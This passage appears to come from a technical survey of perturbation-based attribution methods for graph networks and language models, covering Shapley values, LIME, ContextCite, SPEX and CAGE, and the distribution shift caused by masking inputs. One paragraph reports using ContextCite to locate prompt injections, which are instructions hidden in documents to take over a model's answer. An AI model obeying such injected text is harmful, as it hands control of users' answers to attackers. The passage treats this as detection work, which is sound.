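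SeeExplainer next removes each group and each edge between groups in turn, and records how much the output falls. The explanation keeps every group or edge whose removal lowers the output more than removing a single edge does on average. Chen and colleagues give the complexity as $O((m+n)\log n)$ for $m$ edges and $n$ nodes, but that covers only the grouping. Scoring also takes one model run per edge and per group, which is still fewer than a hundred runs for a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds.

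Chen and colleagues compared SeeExplainer with six other methods on ten datasets and two types of network, scoring each method by its deletion score minus its retention score. SeeExplainer scored highest in all 20 comparisons. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, it scored 64.2 with a GIN, against 41.3 for the next-best method. Its narrowest lead was on DHFR, another molecular dataset, where it scored 55.3 with a GCN against 54.4.

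These leads are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't appear to control for the size of the explanations. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over five levels of sparsity, but SeeExplainer sets the size of its subgraph automatically and returns the same one at every level. The fidelity table doesn't give the size of those subgraphs, and larger explanations tend to do better on both tests. The method's nearly perfect stability across sparsity levels, which Chen and colleagues present as a strength, follows directly from returning the same subgraph each time.

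The grouping rule depends only on the graph's shape, not on the atom types or the network being explained. A nitrogen atom and its two oxygen atoms form a path with a ratio of 2/3. Splitting it into one atom and two would lower the total to 1/2, so the group stays whole. A ring of six carbon atoms has a ratio of 1. Cutting it into two paths of three atoms raises the total to 4/3, so SeeExplainer would split the ring even though chemists treat it as one unit.

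Removing a group as a whole captures how the edges inside it work together, but each group still gets a leave-one-out score. In the molecule with two identical toxic groups, removing either group leaves the output unchanged, as does removing any single edge. Every score is 0 and so is the average, so nothing exceeds the threshold and the explanation is empty.

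## Scoring the words and passages behind an output

Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "not bad". It gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for the full phrase, 0.10 for "bad" alone, 0.55 for "not" alone and 0.50 when both words are missing. Leave-one-out scores "not" at $0.80-0.10=0.70$ and "bad" at $0.80-0.55=0.25$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the words can return:

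$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12(0.05+0.70)=0.375,\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\tfrac12(-0.40+0.25)=-0.075$$

The score for "bad" changes sign because leave-one-out measures only what "bad" adds to a text that already contains "not", where "bad" completes a phrase of mild praise. The Shapley value also counts the case without "not", where "bad" is a complaint and lowers the probability by 0.40.

In a local linear fit, the score for "bad" can have either sign. If each removed word multiplies a sample's weight by $q$, as in the example with two toxic groups, the score is $(0.25-0.40q)/(1+q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below 0.625 and negative when it is above. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because this amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. For "not bad", though, the choice is easy once the question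 is specific. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen if the reviewer had left out "bad" needs the score of 0.25.

### Erasure, LIME and sampled Shapley values

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied leave-one-out to language in 2016 and called it erasure. Scoring every word in a 300-word review this way takes 301 model runs, one with each word left out and one on the original text.

LIME works on text as it does on images, with words in place of superpixels. For each sample, it picks how many words to remove, from one to all of them, so the average sample lacks about half the words. LIME's explanations are therefore local only because it gives more weight to samples close to the original.

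One can estimate Shapley values by putting the words back in a limited number of random orders instead of every possible order. With 50 words, 1,000 model runs cover about 20 orders.

Twenty random orders may be too few. Suppose "not bad" appears in a 50-word review whose other words have no effect. In each order, "bad" contributes either 0.25 or −0.40, depending on whether "not" was restored first. Its true score is −0.075, but the average over 20 random orders is positive about 13 percent of the time. Words with strong effects need fewer orders, but anyone who reports a small sampled score should also report its uncertainty.

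### Searching for the best set of words

The retention and deletion tests judge a set of words, while these three methods score words individually and then take the highest. The best set of ten words need not consist of the ten highest-scoring words, for example if several of those repeat the same evidence. Hase and colleagues therefore search for sets directly with a method they call parallel local search:

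1. Fix the number of words to keep (or to remove) and start from a random set of that size.
2. Compute the test score for the set.
3. Try a similar set that the search hasn't tried yet, and move to it only if it scores better.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Ten such searches run in parallel from different starting points, which makes it less likely that all of them get stuck on a poor set.

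Hase and colleagues compared the method with LIME and several others on six text-classification datasets, explaining 500 texts from each. They allowed every method the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation. They also included random search, which draws random sets of words of the right size and keeps the one with the best test score. LIME and all the search methods removed words by blocking attention.

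The table gives results for ordinarily trained BERT models on five of the datasets, in percentage points. Lower is better for retention and higher is better for deletion.

| Dataset | Retention: LIME | Random search | Local search | Deletion: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
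| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison on models also trained on texts with missing words, giving ten comparisons per test. LIME lost to random search in nine of the ten retention comparisons but beat it in seven of the ten deletion comparisons. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. A gradient search modelled on Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks, but with each word either selected or not, lost to random search in all 20 comparisons.

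Random search does well on SNLI partly because the texts are short. A 20-word text has only 190 word pairs, so 1,000 random draws will find nearly all of them. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has much longer passages, and local search beat random search by 17 points on deletion there.

LIME's scores were also a poor guide for a search. Another method from Hase and colleagues used a quarter of the budget to run LIME and the rest to test sets in an order based on LIME's scores. On the ordinarily trained models, it did about as well as random search and sometimes worse.

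However, the comparison favored the search methods. Random search and local search both choose a set using the same score that is later used to evaluate it, and they run separately for each test. LIME produces a single ranking without using either score. The results are a good reason to search when the goal is a small set of words that sustains a prediction, but they don't show that LIME's coefficients are wrong as estimates of each word's average effect.

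A method that optimises a score will also exploit any flaw in it. The negative retention scores mean the model was more confident with most of the text hidden than with the full text visible. This increase in confidence may come partly from removing distracting words and partly from how the model behaves on unfamiliar input.

### ContextCite and long prompts

A chatbot that answers from retrieved articles may have hundreds of sentences in its prompt, and each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of runs by assuming that only a few sentences matter to any one statement in the chatbot's answer.

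ContextCite splits the supplied text into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and keeps or deletes each one with a probability of one half. For each of $n$ such versions $v$, the model calculates the probability $f(v)$ of the original response. The method converts these probabilities to log odds and fits a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)}-b-w^{\top}v_j\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

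The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of source $i$. Unlike LIME, this method counts all the versions equally, so it fits the model's behaviour under any combination of deletions, not only small ones.

If $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k\log d$. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, an answer about the weather in Antarctica relied mainly on two of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to find them. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs plus the original. The 32 runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the response.

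Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning, both when the team removed the top-scoring sources and when it used the scores to predict the effect of random deletions. The version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression did worse than ContextCite, especially with few runs.

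The scores identify sources that caused a statement, which may differ from sources that support it. If a statement misrepresents the source sentence it came from, ContextCite should still give that sentence a high score, but a search for supporting evidence may find nothing. A sentence that fully supports a statement can score zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

Causal scores are useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95 percent of successful attacks, although two of the test sets contained only about 20 cases each. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article with an injected attack, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused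 because of that sentence even without the attack, so ContextCite was probably right to attribute the refusal to it instead of to the attack, which was the expected answer.

Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says where "he" travels, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The score for Charlie's sentence then includes the effect of the false claim that John travels there.

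### When a linear fit is enough

A linear fit is enough when the effects of the parts are additive. In the Antarctica example, removing both important sentences lowered the log odds by about as much as the two separate removals combined.

"Not bad" fails this condition. The best linear fit to its four probabilities, with equal weights, gives the same scores as the Shapley value:

| Words kept | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
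|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| not | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Every prediction is off by about 0.16, and the fit wrongly implies that deleting "bad" would make the review more positive.

With more words, testing every combination is infeasible, but one can leave some random masks out of the fit and check how well the scores predict the outputs on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend this check to users and measure agreement by rank correlation, which is lenient. For "not bad" the rank correlation is 0.8, because only two of the four inputs swap places in the ranking. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, is only 0.58, which shows the problem more clearly.

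Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear fit to fail when many sources contain the same information, like the two identical toxic groups. With two copies of a fact, a quarter of the held-out masks drop both, so testing on them will reveal the error. If there are ten copies, only one mask in 1,024 drops them all, and a set of 32 masks has about a 3 percent chance of including one that does. The fit will then usually give every copy a score near zero, and testing on held-out masks will usually not reveal the error.

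If all the scores are near zero, one extra run with no sources shows why. If the response becomes much less likely, the prompt probably contains redundant evidence. If the response stays just as likely, the model didn't need the sources.

### From sentences down to words

Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a linear fit tends to suit sentences better than words, because words depend more on one another. When word scores are needed, MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves many runs by scoring sentences first. At ten runs per unit, scoring every word in a document of 30 sentences with 20 words each would take 6,000 runs. Scoring the 30 sentences takes 300. Splitting the top two into words leaves 28 sentences and 40 words, which take another 680 runs, for a total of 980.

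MExGen keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of units. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, draws a fixed number of samples per unit, such as ten, and removes only a few units at a time. Removing so few keeps the samples close to the original text, so C-LIME's scores should be closer to leave-one-out scores than ContextCite's are.

The other method, L-SHAP, is a local form of the Shapley value. It tests a unit $s$ only in combination with its neighbours in the text:

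$$\xi_s=\sum_{A}\frac{S(x^{(A)})-S(x^{(A\cup\{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}$$

$A$ runs over small sets of units near $s$, $x^{(A)}$ is the text with those units replaced, $S$ is the number that measures the output, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of sets of size $|A|$. Everything outside the neighbourhood stays in place. In "not at all bad", a neighbourhood of two words on each side of "bad" excludes "not". L-SHAP would never test "bad" without "not", so it would probably give "bad" a positive score, as leave-one-out does.

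Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran a deletion test on five combinations of dataset and model, using summaries and short answers. C-LIME scored best or tied for best in four. The differences were often small. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, C-LIME scored 61.2, L-SHAP and leave-one-out 59.9, and PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software, 59.4. Leave-one-out fell further behind on Flan-UL2, the largest of the three models at 20 billion parameters, with 18.4 against 21.3 on one set of summaries.

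*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It scores the sentences of a passage with L-SHAP, then scores the words in the highest-scoring sentence. This saves computation, but a mistake at the sentence level carries over to the words. If the answer combines facts from two sentences, the method scores the words of only one. If two sentences state the same fact, both may score low, and the method may instead score the words of an irrelevant third sentence.

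### Interactions among many parts

Scores for single words can't express that "not" reverses "bad", however many times the model is run. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *SPEX*, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" each with positive sentiment, although it comes from the two words together.

A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a small number of combinations have a noticeable effect and that most of those involve few words. It writes the output as a sum with one term for each combination:

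$$f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each word kept, $k$ marks the words in a combination, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts how many of those words the mask keeps. This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. For "not bad", the pair's coefficient is $F=0.1625$. Its term adds 0.1625 when both words or neither are present and subtracts it when only one is. These adjustments equal the linear fit's errors on the four inputs.

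To find the large coefficients without testing every combination, SPEX chooses its masks in advance:

1. It designs a group of masks so that the combinations fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total of the coefficients in each bin. Because few combinations matter, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the measurements with some of the words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of signs identifies the words, much as an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message.
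3. It uses what it has found to update the bins and tries again on those it couldn't decode. Three independent ways of sorting combinations into bins make it unlikely that two large coefficients always share one.

The number of runs is about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ for $n$ parts. Kang and colleagues set $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$, where $t$ roughly limits how many parts a combination can have. With a base-2 logarithm, that is about 38,000 runs for 1,000 words, which is far fewer than the number of word pairs but still a lot for a single explanation.

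The SPEX paper tests its method on film reviews with a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It measures $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per example. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that don't model interactions. On short inputs, it did about as well as methods that enumerate every combination up to a fixed size.

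One of the datasets, HotpotQA, contains questions that require facts from several articles. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX also recovered marked sentences at a higher rate than two rival methods. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a set of sentences without indicating how they interact, while SPEX returns interactions, and that the tests cover only a few datasets. The recovery score also doesn't account for interactions, since a single marked sentence gets as much credit as the correct group of three.

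Interactions can suggest why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle. Their explanation is plausible, and one could test it further by telling the same story with a different vehicle.

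*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of model runs by assuming that when a large combination matters, some of its smaller parts usually matter too. The method fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. Each branch of a tree depends on whether certain parts of the input are present, so a branch with three conditions can represent a three-way interaction. *ProxySPEX* reports using a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and predicting outputs 20 percent better than methods without interactions. It would have more difficulty finding a combination whose parts have no effect on their own.

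For a prompt of 100 sentences, the costs compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Main assumption | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Single removals are enough | 101 |
| C-LIME | Effects add up near the original prompt | 1,000 |
| ContextCite | Effects add up everywhere and few sentences matter | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | Few combinations matter, and most are small | 26,000 |
| ProxySPEX | Large combinations come with smaller ones | 2,600 |

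The linear fit takes little compute, so it is sensible to start with it, check it on held-out masks, and look for interactions only if its predictions on those masks are poor.

### Influence through the model's own sentences

All of these methods can miss evidence that affects an answer indirectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. Deleting the source with the birth year makes the first statement less likely, but the second stays likely because the model's input still includes "1990" from earlier in the response. An explanation of the second statement may therefore identify no source. Explaining the whole response would identify the source, but wouldn't show that the age depends on it.

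The problem grows when a model reasons through many steps before it answers. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address it with a method called CAGE. They start from any attribution method that can score the earlier sentences for each generated sentence, including sentences that the model itself wrote. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The results form a table $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of sentence $i$ that comes directly from sentence $j$. Indirect influence follows from multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the paths:

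$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

For example, a prompt contains three facts: Ana has three boxes, each box holds four pens, and she gives away five pens. The model writes "She has 12 pens" and then "She has 7 left". Suppose "She has 12 pens" depends equally on the first two facts, and "She has 7 left" depends 0.6 on "She has 12 pens" and 0.4 on the third fact. An explanation of "She has 7 left" that counts only direct influence credits only the third fact. CAGE gives the three facts scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

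Scoring with leave-one-out as the base method needn't take many runs. The response stays fixed, so one run with a sentence removed shows that sentence's effect on every later sentence.

CAGE's assumptions limit what its scores mean. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative values can cancel out or grow out of control as they pass through the graph, and they report that allowing them made the explanations worse. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 can also overstate the prompt's influence. If the model answers from memory and every sentence in the prompt has only a tiny effect, the prompt still gets full credit for the answer. The raw scores would show how small the effects were, so it makes sense to check them first.

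Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct influence alone, using five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were listing facts from a prompt, solving arithmetic problems and answering multi-step questions. CAGE did better in all 80 deletion-test comparisons in their main results. The average improvement was 16 percent on arithmetic and 11 percent on the other two tasks. Each comparison used the same base scores for both methods, so the gain comes from following the indirect paths.

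Their larger headline figure, an average gain of 40 percent, comes from a different measure. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and counted a necessary sentence as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times the credit it would get if the necessary sentences split all the credit equally. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. But an explanation that credits every sentence equally gets a perfect score when a problem has as many irrelevant sentences as necessary ones. Following indirect paths tends to spread credit more widely, so part of the gain could come from the spreading alone.

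## When the altered input is unlike the training data

A perturbation score depends on the model's output for an input with parts missing. Methods developed on images assume that some value can represent "absent", that removing parts leaves the rest unchanged, that the partial input is still meaningful, and that the model learned from data how to respond to it. Images don't fully satisfy these assumptions, but graphs and text violate them in more ways.

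### Four assumptions tested on graphs and text

A grey square is a tolerable replacement for part of a photograph because ordinary photographs also contain plain grey areas, but no molecule contains an atom whose features are all zero. Hase and colleagues give an example of the same problem in text. Suppose BERT is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, and its predictions are then explained by replacing the word with the MASK token. Every altered input is then a lone MASK, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. One training run might give it a probability of 0.5 for "positive" and another run 0.9. A word that both classifiers rate at 0.7 then scores 0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

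Hiding a dog's ear leaves the pixels of its nose alone. In a graph, deleting an edge can change the weights on neighbouring edges, which is one reason to suppress the message instead. But masking messages has a side effect too, as Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, show. Suppose edge $e$ supplies a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared size of the messages in a layer, and the mask multiplies its message by $\rho_e$. The fraction of the total that survives is

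$$\sum_e \rho_e^2\,\eta_e$$

If a mask keeps five of 30 equally strong messages, only a sixth of the total signal is left, so the receiving nodes pass weaker states to the next layer. Luo, Yin and colleagues found this loss even when they took the mask from the reference explanation, and it grew from layer to layer. A fall in the output may therefore reflect weak signals throughout the network as well as the absence of particular edges.

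An image of a dog usually still looks like a dog when part of it is hidden, but a benzene ring that loses one bond becomes a chain of six carbon atoms. If the dataset marks those atoms as aromatic, the altered input is contradictory, because only atoms in rings can be aromatic. The retention test removes even more, keeping only a fragment. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nitro group, which has just two edges, cut out of a mutagenic molecule. A network that adds up its final node states gets a far smaller total from the group's three atoms than from a whole molecule, while one that averages them gets an average over three atoms, two of which are oxygen. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues) describes this as a weakness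 of most tests for graph explanations, and of many explanation methods, because they feed the subgraph to the model on its own.

Deleting a word can change a text's meaning while leaving the input in distribution. Removing "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence of a kind common in any sentiment classifier's training data, and the classifier correctly labels it positive. But the new sentence makes the opposite claim, so it isn't simply the original review with some information withheld. This is harmless for the score of "not", since the changed label shows that the word mattered. It matters more for the score of "good", because a method that removes many words at once, such as LIME, bases that score partly on versions of the review in which "good" is praise.

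An altered input can be misleading even if it resembles the training data. It can also be meaningful but unlike that data, as with a very small molecule. Researchers have argued mostly about inputs unlike the training data, for which the model never learned an answer.

### What a fall in the output proves

Much later work starts from an objection that Hooker and colleagues raised in 2019. If a model does worse without its top-ranked features, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input, and the drop in performance isn't enough to tell which. Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the same features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model does clearly worse, the features carried information that the rest of the data can't replace.

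Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, list several problems with retraining. It takes a lot of computation. It also leaks the true label, presumably because the explanations depend on the label, so the new model can learn from the pattern of missing words. If the new model does well, the explanation may have been wrong, or the data may contain the same information twice. A later version recomputes the ranking after each removal to separate these cases. Finally, the test measures the new model rather than the one that was explained.

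Hase and colleagues reject Hooker's argument for a different reason. They say that, for a given trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the prediction to change. Asking what the output would have been if the training data had included similar inputs means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues still object to unfamiliar inputs, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. When an input is unlike anything in training, the output also depends on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings, as in the example with the lone MASK. They call explanations that rely on such inputs socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people take them to convey. The same objection applies to deletion and retention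 tests that use these inputs.

Despite this argument, perturbation can still be used to measure the sensitivity of a fixed model, as long as the result is described that way. Someone who runs a classifier on badly scanned documents needs to know what it does when a word is illegible. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model learned its reaction or whether the reaction is an accident of the random seed. The experiment can show that replacing a word with MASK lowers the classifier's probability by 0.4, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that the model learned to treat the word as evidence.

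*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses a stricter standard, calling an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effect of an alteration and the model's training covered that kind of alteration. A score that perfectly predicts the model's reaction to an alteration outside its training therefore fails. This standard seems too strict for the scanned documents, but about right for claims about what a model has learned.

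### Detecting a shift

The easiest check is to remove random parts of the input and measure accuracy. Some drop is unavoidable because information is missing, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the altered input is unlike the training data. To address this, Hase and colleagues compare several ways of removing the same words. Madsen and colleagues mask every word, leaving only the length of the text. A model that treats masks as missing information should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. The RoBERTa models they trained in the ordinary way did worse. For example, if 60 percent of reviews are positive, always guessing "positive" scores 60 percent, while a model that labels every fully masked review "negative" scores only 40 percent.

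A more expensive check, which not everyone can afford, is to train the model several times with different random seeds. If the models' predictions agree on intact inputs but disagree on altered ones, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. The cause is less clear if the models disagree in their scores for the parts of an input. Equally accurate models can rely on different evidence, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes from earlier work, so attributions can differ between seeds even when every input is familiar. Hase and colleagues leave to future work a closer study of how seeds affect explanations.

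In *MixupExplainer*, Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) looked for the shift inside the model by comparing a graph network's final representation of each graph with its representation of the reference explanation alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.579 on BA-2Motifs and 0.962 on Tree-Circles, where the task is to identify nodes that belong to a planted cycle, so the shift varies a lot between datasets. A low similarity doesn't prove that an input is out of distribution, though, because two ordinary graphs can also have very different representations. Comparing these averages with the similarities among intact graphs would make them easier to interpret.

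For text, Madsen and colleagues use a statistical test called MaSF to compare altered texts with a set of validation texts. It records which values the model's internal embeddings take on the validation texts, measures how extreme the values are for an altered text, and combines the results into a single p-value. A low p-value indicates a distribution shift, but a high one doesn't rule it out.

### Training on texts with missing words

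Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which adds altered inputs to the training data so that the model has already been trained on similar ones when it is explained. Each text in a training batch appears twice with the same label, once intact and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its words. The method picks the remaining words at random because computing real explanations during training would take far too long.

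This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and required more computation because the batches were twice as large. But it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal operation then made almost no difference. The largest remaining difference reported was 2.23 points, between blocking attention and using zero embeddings with 80 percent of the words removed.

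Explanations of the retrained models scored worse. The table shows the scores that random search reached. Lower scores are better for retention, and higher scores are better for deletion.

| Dataset | Retention: ordinary training | Counterfactual training | Deletion: ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
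| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

On SNLI, the ordinary models were slightly more confident with a few selected words than with the full text. But 5 percent of a 20-word example is one word, which is rarely enough to tell whether one sentence implies another. After counterfactual training, confidence fell by 15 points when most of the text was missing, so the ordinary models' explanations had evidently looked better than they were. The retention scores changed much less on the other four datasets.

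Hase and colleagues interpret the lower deletion scores in the same way, because on unfamiliar text it is easier to find words whose removal reduces the model's confidence to 0. But the training itself could also explain the lower scores. A model trained to classify texts from a twentieth of their words should get better at using whatever evidence remains, and that alone would lower its deletion scores. The SNLI retention result is stronger evidence, since practice with partial texts would normally help a model pass the retention test.

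Keeping the original label can also teach the model something false. If the alteration deletes "not" from "The film is not good", the training data will contain "The film is good" with the label "negative". If MASK replaces "not" instead, the label makes more sense because the missing word could be "not", though the model should become less certain. Hase and colleagues recommend deletion, MASK and blocked attention equally for counterfactual training, but this example is a reason to prefer MASK.

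Madsen and colleagues extend the idea with masked fine-tuning. They leave half the texts in each batch intact and mask some of the words in the rest, with a different share for each text, from 0 to 100 percent. On 16 datasets, this didn't reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on intact texts, and on fully masked texts the models did about as well as guessing the most common label. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, training was unstable in up to three of five runs of the larger model.

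Madsen and colleagues then used MaSF to check texts whose most important words they had masked. Only the models with masked fine-tuning consistently passed. A few datasets, such as the reasoning task bAbI-2, failed when every word was masked, even though accuracy there was as expected. They attribute these failures to the test, which was built from data that included very few fully masked texts.

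With such a model, one can measure faithfulness without retraining. One masks the most important words (say, 10 percent), recomputes the importance scores, masks the next 10 percent, and repeats until every word is masked. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than it does under random masking, and the area between the two accuracy curves measures how much faster. Madsen and colleagues compared nine importance measures this way. On the film reviews of SST-2, a search that optimises the masking order scored 56.4, leave-one-out 51.6, and integrated gradients 31.8, while one simpler gradient method scored −3.7, which is worse than random. On bAbI-2, the search, leave-one-out and integrated gradients scored almost the same, at 41.1, 40.2 and 40.3 respectively.

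Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. But those methods build their scores with the same operation that the test uses, which weakens this conclusion. They also don't compare their results with ordinary models, because they consider the test invalid for such models, so the experiments don't show how much masked fine-tuning itself improved the explanations.

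Masked fine-tuning requires a language model already trained with the MASK token, so it doesn't transfer directly to the autoregressive models behind chatbots. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs trained to fill in masked text throughout pretraining. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10 percent of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B also has other built-in constraints, so these figures don't isolate the effect of learning from masked text on performance.

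*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, warned that soft masks can add new meaning or noise to a graph. *From Binary to Continuous* (2025) uses retraining to address this, since a graph network trained on ordinary edges was not trained on edges with fractional weights such as 0.4. The method finds a fairly large explanation, gives different weights to the edges inside and outside it, and retrains the network on the weighted graphs. It then repeats these steps with smaller and smaller explanations. This could become circular, because the retrained network may come to depend on the edges that the explainer selected early on.

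### Completing the graph around an explanation

Another approach leaves the network alone and gives it a more normal graph. MixupExplainer places the explanation of one graph in the surroundings of another. Let $M_a$ and $M_b$ be the edge masks that the explainer produces for graphs $a$ and $b$, and let $A_b$ be the edges of $b$. The mixed graph has the edge weights

$$M^{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda M_a+(A_b-\lambda M_b)$$

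With $\lambda=1$, the mixed graph contains the explanation of $a$ and everything in $b$ except $b$'s explanation. A few random edges join the two parts. The explainer then adjusts its masks until the network gives the mixed graph the label of $a$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing removes the shift if explanations occur independently of their surroundings. This assumption fits BA-2Motifs well, because its makers attached house and cycle motifs to random graphs. It doesn't fit molecules well, because a nitro group has to attach to something and each atom can form only a limited number of bonds. A randomly placed edge could easily give a carbon atom five bonds, when carbon normally forms at most four.

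The table compares representations before and after mixing. It also shows PGExplainer's AUC for finding the marked edges, which is the probability that it scores a random marked edge higher than a random unmarked one (0.5 is chance).

| Dataset | Similarity to original: explanation alone | Mixed graph | PGExplainer AUC | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.574 | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
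| BA-Community | 0.483 | 0.644 | 0.829 | 0.955 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.629 | 0.810 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.579 | 0.901 | 0.679 | 0.920 |
| MUTAG | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.843 | 0.871 |

The AUC rose most on BA-2Motifs, by 35.5 percent. On MUTAG, the only real dataset, the gain of 0.028 was much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.08. GNNExplainer's AUC on Tree-Grid improved by 32.2 percent, but only from 0.379, which is worse than chance, to 0.501, which is roughly chance level.

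Zhang and colleagues report that explanations improved most where the representations moved closest to the originals. The averages in the table support this only weakly (the correlation between the two gains is about 0.4), partly because PGExplainer was already almost perfect on BA-Shapes. One of their own checks also fits the theory poorly, because the best setting on BA-2Motifs was $\lambda=0.1$, which includes the explanation of $a$ at a tenth of its strength and keeps at least nine-tenths of the explanation of $b$. The method may therefore work for some reason other than the one in the proof.

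ProxyExplainer, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, builds a proxy graph from the original graph without borrowing from unrelated ones. One neural network reconstructs the explanation, and another generates a variation on the rest of the graph. The method joins their outputs to form the proxy. Training alternates between teaching the generator to make proxies that resemble the original graph and teaching the explainer to choose subgraphs whose proxies keep the original label.

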